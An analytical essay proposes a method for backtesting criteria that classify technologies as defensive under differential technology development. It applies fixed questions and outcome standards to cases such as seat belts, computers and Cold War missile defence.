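# Testing criteria for defensive technology against the history of past technologies

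## What it means to test a defensive ranking on past technologies

Differential technology development is a strategy for managing the risks of new technologies by influencing the order in which they arrive. Its supporters want technologies that reduce a risk to come before technologies that raise it. For example, they want a broad vaccine to arrive before an engineered virus. Following the strategy means sorting technologies before most of their effects have occurred, and several writers have offered criteria for doing so. One way to test these criteria is to apply them to technologies whose later history is known, such as antibiotics or the internet, using only what people knew when those technologies were new.

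### From Bostrom's definition to "risk-sensitive innovation"

The idea is much older than its name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg suggests that the first to try it may have been the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He wrote that someone will probably develop any technology that promises large profits, and that no ban can be fully enforced if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere, because a single breach might end humanity. Bostrom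 argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what sequence. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics to advance ahead of biological weapons. He considered a development neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it first. He also singled out a few technologies, including information technology, surveillance and superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), as worth promoting because they help against many threats at once.

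That last group has aged unevenly. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. In 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology, against which a superintelligence might help, and fewer worried about superintelligence. Two decades later, more people worried about superintelligence than about nanotechnology. Nielsen wonders how far such lists simply reflect people's current worries. He also disagrees about surveillance, which he expects to increase risk unless it is designed very carefully.

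Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors gave the idea its fullest academic treatment. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, circulated a first version, and the journal *Science and Public Policy* published a later one, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), under the new name. They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology, which Sandberg, one of the five, explains with examples:

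- A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. Permissive action links, the coded locks that began to guard American nuclear weapons in the 1960s, are one example. (Military resentment held up their use for years, and Sandberg cites a report that the codes may have been all zeros.)
- A defensive technology leaves the dangerous technology as it is and reduces the harm. Sandberg's example is the car seat belt, though one could as easily call a seat belt a modification of the car.
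- A substitute technology delivers the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

Sandbrink and colleagues write that this approach is useful only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. They judge that both are sometimes possible. Testing the criteria on past technologies provides evidence only about whether people can anticipate a technology's effects. Even if the criteria were right about every past technology, we still wouldn't know whether a funder or regulator could have changed the timing.

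### d/acc and the offence-defence balance

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added a political aim to the idea in "My techno-optimism", a late-2023 essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He restated his view in *d/acc* (2025), whose name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants people to build technologies that favour defence without handing more power to central authorities. He thinks the two aims belong together because free societies do well where defence is easy. If attack is easy, he expects a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest, or by someone who poses as a protector and never leaves. He also holds that central authorities are often the source of the danger, so a monitoring network under one government's control could fail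 his test even if it passed Bostrom's.

Both proposals rest on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it, for given parties and a given aim. Scholars of international relations have long used this balance to explain why wars break out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies it to dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. It recommends spreading them widely if they favour defence, and holding them back if they favour offence and could cause a catastrophe. Much of biotechnology looks dangerous by that rule, because developing a cure takes longer than making and releasing a new pathogen.

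The words "for given parties and a given aim" matter, as Nielsen shows with the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts thought this seemingly defensive plan would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that can stop incoming missiles has less to fear from retaliation and may be readier to strike first. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) finds the same problem with classifying weapons generally, because much depends on how people use them. It still uses "offensive" and "defensive" as rough guides. For example, a weapon fixed to one spot is usually there to defend it.

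Nielsen has met well-informed people who find a given technology obviously defensive and others who find it obviously offensive. He thinks this is a serious problem, because funders increasingly pay for work under the heading of differential development and could make matters worse by misclassifying technologies. Misclassification matters even more to anyone who hopes defensive technology can replace strict regulation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about that hope because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain, and it lists the question of which domains need them most as open. One of Nielsen's suggestions is to do more in-depth historical surveys to find out which technologies had consequences that surprised people, and a backtest is a stricter form of that exercise.

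### What a backtest is, and why one might believe it

To backtest a rule is to apply it to past cases, using only the information available at the time, and then compare its verdicts with what happened. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey at breakfast, and she wants to test this habit against a year of entries in her weather diary. She covers the afternoon entries, reads each morning's entry, and writes down "umbrella" or "no umbrella". Then she uncovers the afternoon entries and counts how often she was right. Breakfast is her decision date, the point at which she judges each case, and she may use later information only to check her verdicts.

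For a technology, the decision date is a year in which somebody could still have sped up or delayed its development. A newspaper report from ten years later contains information that wasn't available at that date.

The argument for doing this with criteria for defensive technology runs as follows:

1. Someone who uses the criteria to call a technology defensive is predicting its effects.
2. People now know what effects past technologies had.
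3. An assessor today can apply the criteria to what people knew at the decision date.
4. So if the verdicts agree with history, the agreement supports the criteria, and if they disagree, that counts against them.

Calling a technology defensive amounts to a prediction only if the criteria are definite enough that it could turn out false. Nielsen points out that a vaccine protects people from disease, but that an army could also use one as a weapon by denying it to the other side. If an assessor can choose either description after seeing the outcome, any outcome fits the prediction. Assessors therefore have to turn the criteria into fixed questions with fixed answers before they look at any case.

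The effects of past technologies are also hard to know. The relevant effect is the difference between the history in which a technology came when it did and one in which it came later, and nobody has observed the second. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long sea voyages, and he believes the opposite order would have prevented the great epidemics of the New World, which is a reasonable guess. He also lists the internet and encryption among the technologies whose overall value is unsettled or deeply contested, so anyone who wants to grade a ranking's verdict on those two must first say what would count as the right answer.

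Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it, makes it hard to apply the criteria only to what people knew at the time. An assessor cannot forget, for example, that antibiotics worked. If the ranking agrees with the historical record, how strongly that supports the criteria depends on how many cases there are, how they were chosen, and whether technologies of the last century resemble the ones that funders must sort now.

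### What people have already tested

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a systematic backtest of the criteria for differential technology development. Writers on the subject use history as illustration. Sandberg gives the example of Hiram Maxim, who said that the machine gun he invented would make war impossible. He also describes how Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they thought it unimportant. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg contrasts these cases with nuclear weapons, whose destructiveness people could anticipate long before anyone built one because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. He concludes that foresight is often unreliable and sometimes possible, which seems right. But he chose these examples knowing their outcomes,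 and there are too few of them to show how often foresight succeeds.

The nearest thing to a real backtest comes from the study of war. Keir Lieber tested the common view that some inventions favour attackers and others favour defenders, first in *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) and later at book length in *War and the Engineers*. According to Damon Coletta's review of the book, the rule being tested was that mobility helps the attacker and firepower helps the defender. Lieber applied it to four developments since 1850. Railways and tanks should have favoured attack, while rifled small arms and modern artillery, and later nuclear weapons, should have favoured defence. The rule did badly, because governments could also use the new mobility for defence and armies found ways around firepower. Lieber allowed that technology can occasionally favour one side, but concluded that beliefs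 about the balance have "little effect on the likelihood of war".

James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) covers a longer period. Fearon argued that, for changes in military technology and organisation, the record points to "a surprising reversal" of the usual view that war becomes more likely when attackers have the advantage.

Lieber and Fearon were asking about war between states, not whether a particular harm fell, so neither result settles much about vaccines or encryption. But Coletta's main objection to Lieber also applies to civilian technologies. Lieber separates equipment from doctrine, an army's ideas about how to fight, while the theorist he criticises most, Stephen Van Evera, treats them together. Lieber argues that equipment is easier to measure and that powerful armies soon find the best use for it anyway. Coletta doubts that they find it so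 quickly, and points to the long German reorganisation between the world wars. Someone classifying a civilian technology faces the same choice. Assessing only the device misses whatever depends on how people organise around it, but including the organisation often means describing something that does not yet exist at the decision date.

Researchers have also scored old forecasts, which differs from backtesting because they grade predictions people actually made instead of applying a rule to old evidence. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical expertise improved accuracy only weakly, if at all. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about technological change itself. This is discouraging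 for defensive rankings, because calling a technology defensive is a prediction about its effects.

The subject of the forecast seems to matter as well. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* scored 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. About 80% of those on computers and communication proved correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. But Kahn and Wiener were forecasting which innovations would appear, and someone could accurately foresee a worldwide computer network without knowing whom it would protect.

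### The four cases

The cases in this test are public-key cryptography (which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key), the internet, antibiotics and satellite imagery. They were chosen because they are familiar rather than sampled from a list of twentieth-century technologies, and failed inventions had no chance of being included.

Three of the four fall roughly under antibacterial drugs, information technology and surveillance, all of which Bostrom recommended in 2002. His approval hardly counts as a successful forecast, since doctors had by then been prescribing antibiotics for some sixty years. Sandberg recounts that the United States government tried to limit the spread of the fourth, advanced encryption, during the 1990s because it feared for national security and expected criminals to use it. A fair test has to set its decision dates early enough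 that the assessor cannot draw on either Bostrom's experience or the government's.

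## Turning the published criteria into questions that can fail

Writers on differential development mostly offer principles and examples, which are too loose for a backtest. This test therefore turns the published criteria into five questions, each with a short list of permitted answers:

1. Direct action: does the technology act on the harm itself? (Yes or no.)
2. Asymmetric use: does it protect better than it harms, whoever holds it? (Yes, about equal, or it harms better.)
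3. Scaling: does defence keep its advantage as both sides invest more? (Yes, no or unclear.)
4. Distribution: does it work without concentrating power? (Yes or no.)
5. Predictability: do its effects follow from defining features and a narrow purpose? (Yes or no.)

Nobody seems to have published these questions as a set. Their wording and the rule for combining the answers are new, so a bad score might mean that the criteria are poor, or only that the test combines them badly.

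### Direct action and predictability

The questions about direct action and predictability come from Sandberg, who draws on older work about "technological fixes", attempts to solve a human problem with a device. Such a fix tends to work when most of the causal steps from problem to solution happen within the technology itself. Sandberg concludes that a technology meant to make another safer should ideally act directly on the problem the other causes.

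"Directly" needs a definition before anyone can answer no. Here, an effect is direct only if the device reduces the harm by working as designed, without anyone else having to respond well. A sprinkler passes because it puts water on the fire, but a smoke alarm fails because somebody has to wake up, believe it and leave the house. This definition is stricter than Sandberg's wording, and it excludes smoke alarms even though they save lives. But an assessor in the year a device appears can usually see what the device does, and can rarely see how people will respond to it.

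Sandberg lists two further conditions for a successful fix. People must be able to assess its effects by criteria that few dispute, and research must be improving a standard technical core that already exists. Disputed criteria make the outcome harder to score, and research is more likely to fail without an existing technical core. Neither condition helps an assessor determine whom a finished technology will protect, so neither became a question.

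Sandberg expects a risk to be more predictable when it comes from a technology's defining features. In gain-of-function research, for instance, scientists make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible, and anyone who reads a description of the experiment can see why an accident would be dangerous. Risks are also easier to anticipate when a technology improves in small steps. People can project from the steady fall in the cost of reading DNA that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible. Slow adoption helps too, because people can watch what the technology does, as they did with cars before adding safety features.

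Slow spread doesn't help in a backtest, though, because the evidence from watching a technology spread comes after the decision date, and an assessor at that date could not know that it would spread slowly. So the predictability question is about defining features, and the assessor may use the record of earlier versions as supporting evidence. The words "narrow purpose" come from Sandberg's warning about general-purpose technologies, which he considers unpredictable and often a complicated mixture of good and bad. He also trusts forecasts less when the effects arrive through several steps.

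The predictability question covers only knowledge of a technology's risks, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends considering separately from control over them. Sandberg mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which implies that people are rarely aware of a technology when they could influence it most. At an early decision date, people have plenty of room to influence the technology but very little evidence about its risks, so the answer to the predictability question will often be no.

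### Asymmetric use and distribution

Buterin supplied the next two criteria, but his first definition of attack is too broad to use as it stands. His 2023 essay, quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), defines attacking people as doing things "that go against their interests, that they feel the need to react to". A bakery that opens across the street from another and charges less would meet this definition. An assessor therefore has to name the harm and the parties before answering, as when measuring the offence-defence balance.

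The restatement in *d/acc* is more useful. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people are in charge of it, and he would achieve this by building tools that are naturally better for making and protecting things than for destroying them. This suggests asking whether, if everybody had the device, including the people one would least like to have it, the people it protects would gain more than the people it helps to do harm. For example, an excellent lock on a burglar's own front door does not make him much more dangerous.

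A bulletproof vest is harder to assess. It protects whoever wears it, and it makes a bank robber more dangerous, so asking whether a technology's function is protective isn't enough. The assessor has to estimate how many wearers are robbers and how much the vest helps them, using what people knew at the decision date. If that evidence doesn't settle the matter, the answer is "about equal".

Distribution is the political half of Buterin's programme. In the passage Nielsen quotes, the best defensive technologies let people defend themselves "without reliance on large centralized actors". *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a short online response, points out, however, that only a large organisation can manufacture solar panels, though a small group can buy and use them. Much of what looks decentralised is likewise produced in a few places and consumed everywhere. A country that tried to build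 the whole supply chain itself would soon run into the bottlenecks.

The test is whether people could keep using the technology if its maker or their government turned against them. A solar panel already on the roof would keep working, but an app that depends on one company's server would not. A technology that people could keep using may still depend on central manufacture, so the assessor notes any such dependence next to the answer.

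The answer on distribution doesn't affect the verdict. If it did, nobody could tell whether a wrong verdict came from misjudging the protection or the politics.

### Scaling

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. Earlier definitions often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million would need $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is often wrong. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, the attacker goes round it. A wall along the whole border costs about twice as much but is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German invasion in 1940 took advantage of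 the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both countries had invested twice as much.

Their second example is a search for software flaws. Attackers want flaws that the defender doesn't know about, and defenders want to find flaws first and repair them. In a simplified version of the model, a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. If the two searches are independent, the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it with probability p(1−p), so on average the attacker has 100·p(1−p) flaws it can still exploit.

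When p is 0.1, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender has closed only 1 of them, leaving 9 open. When p is 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and the defender has closed 25, leaving 25. When p is 0.9, the attacker finds 90 and the defender has closed 81, leaving 9. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until p reaches 0.5 and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

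One can also ask how much an attacker must spend to get a single working flaw. If one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, their formula gives these figures:

| Flaws the defender finds, out of 100 | Working flaws held by an attacker who searches equally hard | Effort an attacker needs to expect one working flaw | Defender's effort per unit of that attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 9 |
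| 50 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The attacker's cost rises throughout the table, but the defender's cost rises faster at first, so the ratio moves in the attacker's favour before it moves back. Whether defence is "winning" at 50 depends on which column one reads, and people disagree about what the balance should measure.

In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed several assumptions, including the first and third of these, and still found the same basic pattern. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, and if both run the same tool and it finds the same flaws for each, the attacker has nothing left to use. New flaws are a bigger worry. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders would have a decisive advantage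 if they could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear, which is a demanding condition. In the model, a flaw is also closed once the defender finds it, but in practice somebody has to write the repair and users have to install it.

The pattern appears when a defender with enough resources can cover every point where an attack might come, and full cover at a point stops the attack there. Missile defence probably fails the first condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works four times in five, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles produce two hits on average, and a hundred produce twenty, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. To do better, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is feasible because the interceptors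 would get in each other's way. They are less sure that a wall would be infeasible with swarms of drones, which can hover and coordinate.

An assessor answers yes on scaling if the evidence at the decision date suggests that defenders could cover the points of attack with a foreseeable level of investment. The answer is no if the defender's advantage shrinks as both sides invest more and no foreseeable level of investment would restore it. Otherwise the answer is "unclear", which will be common because Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing, terrorism and attacks with pathogens to future work, and assessors have to reason about most civilian technologies from scratch.

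### A longer list that gives no verdict

Five questions may seem too few. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, list six elements, each with two dimensions, that affect whether an AI system mainly threatens society or mainly protects it. It is worth sorting the twelve dimensions by whether a developer could describe them before deployment:

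- The developer chooses three of them: who gets access, how elaborately users can interact with the system, and how tightly to control its distribution.
- The developer can test five of them on a finished system: the breadth of its capabilities, their depth, how easily someone could modify it, how easily its knowledge transfers to another system, and how well its technical safeguards hold.
- Two are only partly answerable. A developer knows how large a model is and what hardware it needs, but not how widely people will build it into other products. An auditor can inspect a system before release, while monitoring finds misuse only after people start using it.
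- The last two, geopolitical stability and the strength of regulation, describe the world around the system. Anyone can describe them on a given day, and they may be different a year later.

So an assessor could answer most of the list in advance, but even correct answers on all twelve dimensions might not show whether to call a system defensive. In Corsi and colleagues' example of disinformation, a model with broad capabilities can write false stories on many subjects, and it can also help detect them. If a model is easy to modify, a propagandist can strip out its filters and a defender can adapt it to a new tactic. Because the list doesn't classify systems as defensive or not, it can't be backtested. This is not much of a criticism of the paper, since Corsi and colleagues offer the list as a shared vocabulary and leave measurable indicators to later research.

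Their paper also contains an argument against the whole exercise. They hold that advanced AI systems, with some exceptions, do not inherently favour attack or defence, and that the balance depends on how people develop, deploy and control them. If this is right and also holds for other broad technologies, the best answer to the question about asymmetric use will often be "about equal". This seems plausible for a language model but much less so for a vaccine. The argument does mean that an assessor should say which form of a technology they are judging, since a tool available only to a few licensed users may deserve different answers from the same tool given to everyone.

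### The verdict rule, on seat belts and on a computer

The first three answers determine the verdict. A technology is "defensive" if the answers on direct action and asymmetric use are both yes and the answer on scaling is anything except no. It is "offensive" if it harms better than it protects. In every other case, the test gives no verdict.

A technology can pass the scaling question with an answer of "unclear". Requiring a yes would leave almost every technology without a verdict, because so few kinds of conflict have a model like the one for software flaws. This leniency will let through some technologies whose advantage later fades.

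Unlike the first three questions, predictability is handled by running each case twice. In the first run, the test gives no verdict if the answer on predictability is no, which follows Sandberg's warning about general-purpose technologies. In the second run, the verdict depends only on the first three answers. If the second run gives good verdicts on technologies that got none in the first, the warning was too cautious, at least for those cases.

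The car seat belt is an easy case. It acts directly on the harm by holding a person in place during a crash. A dangerous driver who wears one gains some safety but almost no new means of hurting people, so the answer on asymmetric use is yes. Scaling hardly applies because no opponent is investing in ways to make crashes worse, so the assessor writes "unclear". Each driver can fasten a belt without anyone's permission. The purpose is narrow, and the benefit follows from what the belt physically does. Both runs return "defensive".

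People who feel safer wearing seat belts may drive faster and hit more pedestrians. An assessor could have thought of this indirect effect when belts were new, but nobody could have said whether it was large without data. The rule ignores indirect effects, which is sensible for seat belts but could be a bad mistake for a technology whose effects are mostly indirect.

The general-purpose computer of the late 1940s gets a no on direct action because it acts on no particular harm. The same machine can calculate a payroll or the path of a shell, and as Sandberg notes, computers allow complex, programmable control of anything that people can control electrically. Asymmetric use is "about equal", since nothing in the machine favours protectors. Scaling is unclear. Distribution gets a no because only governments and large institutions could afford a computer, though an assessor looking at home computers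 thirty years later would have answered yes. Predictability is clearly a no. The test gives no verdict in either run, because the computer had already failed on direct action.

Reagan's missile shield acts directly on missiles, and a generous assessor might grant that it protects better than it harms. But if the model of the ship also applies to a country, the shield fails the scaling question and does not count as "defensive" under the rule. Whether the model applies is quite uncertain, because a national shield and a ship's defences differ in many ways.

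### What it costs to abstain

Giving no verdict on the computer seems wise, and it may be what Sandbrink and colleagues would want. They describe their approach as one lens for generating options, which people should then weigh more fully, so it doesn't have to produce an answer every time.

However, a funder has to either fund a proposal or turn it down, and a framework that gives no verdict doesn't help with that decision. The hard cases are also the ones where people want help. If a framework gives verdicts only on easy cases such as seat belts and sprinklers, and none on computers, it will have a perfect record but its users will learn nothing new from it.

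For this reason, the test's results include both accuracy and coverage. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, excluding abstentions, and coverage is the share of cases that receive a verdict. Suppose a cautious rule gives verdicts on four technologies out of ten and gets all four right, while a bolder rule gives verdicts on all ten and gets seven right. The cautious rule has 100% accuracy and 40% coverage, and the bolder one has 70% accuracy and 100% coverage. If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, the two rules are equally good, because the bolder rule's three mistakes cancel its three extra successes. If a wrong verdict does more harm than that, as it would when someone speeds up the development of a dangerous weapon by classifying it as defensive, the cautious rule is better.

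This arithmetic makes the cautious rule look better than it is, because it counts every right verdict equally. Four right verdicts on technologies that everyone agreed about should count for less than one right verdict on a technology that informed people disagreed about. With only four cases, each abstention also lowers coverage by 25 percentage points, and a rule that judges a single case can only score 0% or 100% for accuracy.

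## What would count as a correct classification

To judge whether a technology was classified correctly, an assessor must first decide which outcome to look up. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists some of the things people mean when they say that the balance favours one side. They may mean how likely war is, how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how easily a weak country can threaten a strong one, or how much inconvenience defenders put up with. Lohn thinks a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable.

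The test therefore uses three outcome standards, put together for this purpose like the five questions:

1. Direct harm: did the harm that the technology was meant to reduce actually fall?
2. Attacker-defender cost: did a successful attack become dearer relative to the cost of preventing it?
3. Whole-system risk: did total expected harm fall, counting new uses of the technology and other people's reactions to it?

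Suppose shops in a town start selling a much better bicycle lock. Bicycle thefts fall, and a thief now needs an expensive cutting tool, so the lock does well on direct harm and on cost. But if the thieves turn to burglary and start injuring householders, the town as a whole may be worse off.

Direct harm is usually the easiest standard to apply, because somebody has often counted the thefts or deaths. Costs are harder to judge. Lohn mentions that published estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by a factor of a million. Whole-system risk is the hardest to judge, because expected harm includes disasters that could have happened but didn't. It is also what supporters of differential development care about most. The test's questions are mainly about direct harm and cost, so a verdict could be right about everything they cover and still mislead a funder about whole-system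 risk.

### Missile defence

Few technologies have a more protective purpose than missile defense systems, which are meant to destroy nuclear warheads before they land. Yet in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries best able to build them, agreed to build very few. Reagan's 1983 proposal for a missile shield revived an old argument about such systems.

In the mid-1960s the American government had to decide whether to build a missile defence called Nike-X. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* lists several reasons why the decision had become pressing, including that the Soviet Union had begun deploying a missile defence around Moscow.

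In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech given in September 1967, McNamara said that the United States prevented nuclear attack through "assured destruction", the ability to do unacceptable damage to an aggressor even after absorbing a surprise strike. The danger was that a country might gain a "first-strike capability", the ability to destroy the other's means of retaliation. McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, if delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry.

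A rough calculation with these figures shows why a shield could be dangerous. Suppose the Soviet Union had a shield that stopped three-quarters of incoming weapons. If the United States fired all 2,200, then 550 would arrive, which is still more than 400. But if a Soviet first strike had already destroyed half of them, the United States could fire only 1,100, and 275 would arrive. The shield is therefore most useful to a country that has struck first, and its rival can do the same sum. To be sure of landing 400 after losing half its force, the United States would need 3,200 weapons instead of 2,200. (McNamara himself was confident that American weapons could get through Soviet defences.)

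McNamara expected the Soviet Union to reason in the same way about an American shield. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" and predicted that the Soviets would add enough missiles "to cancel out our defensive advantage". Both countries would then have spent a great deal of money, and the world would have more warheads.

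Both governments made this reasoning official in the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), where they wrote that limits on missile defences would do much to slow the competition in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely. The Department of State (1972) told President Nixon that each country could defend two areas, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. One area had to be around the capital, and the other had to contain silos for long-range missiles. Defending silos discourages a first strike because it makes retaliation more certain, whereas defending a population makes retaliation less frightening. The same interceptor can therefore stabilize or destabilize the relationship between two rivals, depending on its location.

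The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, gave one reply when he met President Johnson and McNamara at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records Kosygin as saying that the trouble in the world came much more from offensive weapons than from missile defences. He wanted any talks to cover both. He also said he was shocked that McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the idea that limiting defences could be good baffled Soviet leaders, but by 1972 they were convinced.

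Another reply is that the argument about deterrence applies only to a rival with a large arsenal. A thin shield might stop a missile fired by accident, or an attack by a country with only a few. McNamara accepted some of this, and in the same speech he announced a limited system directed at China. Time's *The Missing Card* reported that the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, opposed a thick defence, which he thought would probably set off another round of the arms race. He approved of the thin one because it might lead to negotiations and prevent a race costing each country $40 billion.

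The United States left the treaty in 2002, and its planned shield, Golden Dome, has revived the dispute. The system is meant to defend against decapitation and rogue attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack aims to kill a country's leaders before they can order retaliation, so protecting them is compatible with McNamara's logic. Still, Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) includes a warning that Golden Dome could cause an arms race without delivering the protection it promises, and Lamb and Grego (2026) also oppose it in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*.

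The case for a thin shield seems right but incomplete, because a rival has to plan for what the shield could become. The treaty's negotiators saw this problem and banned any "base" for a nationwide defence, including large radars that a country might build for some other purpose and later connect to interceptors.

Whether missile defence counts as defensive depends on the standard and on the opponent. Nobody has fired a nuclear missile at the United States or the Soviet Union, so the record of direct harm can't show whether a shield helps. A shield probably makes attack more expensive for a country with five missiles, but much less so for a country with thousands, if McNamara was right that adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. The two governments judged in 1972 that nationwide shields would increase whole-system risk, but neither country built one, so we can't check.

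Van Evera tested offense-defense theory on three cases and found, contrary to Lieber, that real or perceived shifts in the offense-defense balance strongly affect the risk of war. If so, a missile shield that doesn't work could still raise whole-system risk, because the rival might build more missiles to be safe.

### How a local gain for defence can make things worse

A 2026 essay on misconceptions about the offence-defence balance gives an invented example of two rivals, a lowland country and a mountain country. To seize half of the mountain country's territory, the lowland country would have to spend three times as much as its neighbour would need to stop it, so the balance is 3:1. Any ratio above one favours the defender. When the mountain country is the attacker, the balance is 1:6, because the lowland country is exposed and the mountain country has trained its army entirely for attack.

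Multiplying the two gives a compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

Multiplying the two ratios lets us regroup the four costs involved, one of attacking and one of defending for each country. The product equals the lowland country's cost of attacking divided by its own cost of defending, times the same ratio for the mountain country. A product of 1/2 means that, on a geometric average, attacking costs about 0.7 times as much as defending, which creates some pressure to start a war if the two countries expect one.

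The lowland country then builds a wall along its borders, which improves its position as defender from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3/1 × 1/1, or 3:1, so the incentives now favour staying at home over attacking. The wall is therefore a success by the cost standard for these two countries.

However, there is a third country on the coast, which has secretly stockpiled contagious biological weapons. It has never used them against the lowland country because the disease would spread back across the border. The wall keeps infected people out of the coastal country too, and so removes the reason for restraint. Suppose the compound balance between these two is now 1:50. The geometric mean of the two compound balances is:

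√(3 × 1/50) = √0.06 ≈ 0.24

That is roughly 1:4, which favours attack.

These figures don't quite prove that the wall made matters worse, because the essay gives no balance for the coastal country before the wall. The average fell only if that earlier balance was better than about 1:8, which is plausible because the weapon's owner was afraid to use it. The result also depends on giving both conflicts equal weight. If the conflict with the coastal country had less than about a fifth of the total weight, the average would still favour defence, though a conflict involving a contagious weapon might well deserve more than half. How to combine balances across many conflicts is an open question.

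The wall story is contrived, but missile shields raise the same worry. In both cases, protection removes a fear that had been restraining someone.

A partial gain for defence could also do harm between just two countries. Trager (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, a strong advantage for defence is best, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. A strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but the war tends to be short and do relatively little damage. A moderate advantage for attack is worst, because states need many weapons to deter each other and any wars are longer and more destructive. So a technology that moved the world from a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one would help defenders by the cost standard but leave everybody worse off. This is only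 a result in a model, although Trager discusses historical examples, including the world wars.

The standards can also produce different classifications when applied at different scales. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) distinguishes five levels for assessing the balance between offence and defence, from a single computer to the whole of cyberspace. In 2021, for instance, a company could protect a single machine by fixing the serious flaw in log4j, a widely used software library. But the same flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices, and many organisations depended on suppliers that had not yet found every copy.

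### The horizon and the comparison

The result can depend on how many years pass before a technology is scored, and no single period is correct for every technology. A castle finished in 1300 would probably have scored well after 80 years but badly after 200, once cannon could break its walls.

A short horizon, such as ten years, makes a defence look better than it is if the reaction it provokes is slow. The new Soviet missiles that McNamara warned about would show up in the record only after the Soviet Union had built them. A short horizon can also make a defence look worse than it is. In the models that Garfinkel and Dafoe studied, more investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later, so an assessor who stops early might see only the attackers' gains. Over 80 years people have time to adapt, but wars, new laws and other inventions can also affect the figures. Public-key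 cryptography dates from the 1970s, so it doesn't have 80 years of history yet. It is sensible to look at both an early point and a late one, and to say how many years each covers.

Whether a classification is correct also depends on what the invention is compared with. Suppose an invention cuts deaths from some cause from 1,000 a year to 600 as soon as it arrives. Over 80 years it prevents 32,000 deaths compared with a world that never has it, but only 4,000 compared with a world where it arrives ten years later and works equally well. The larger number is relevant to whether the invention was good. Since the criteria are meant to guide decisions about timing, they should be tested with the smaller number, which measures the benefit of having the invention ten years sooner.

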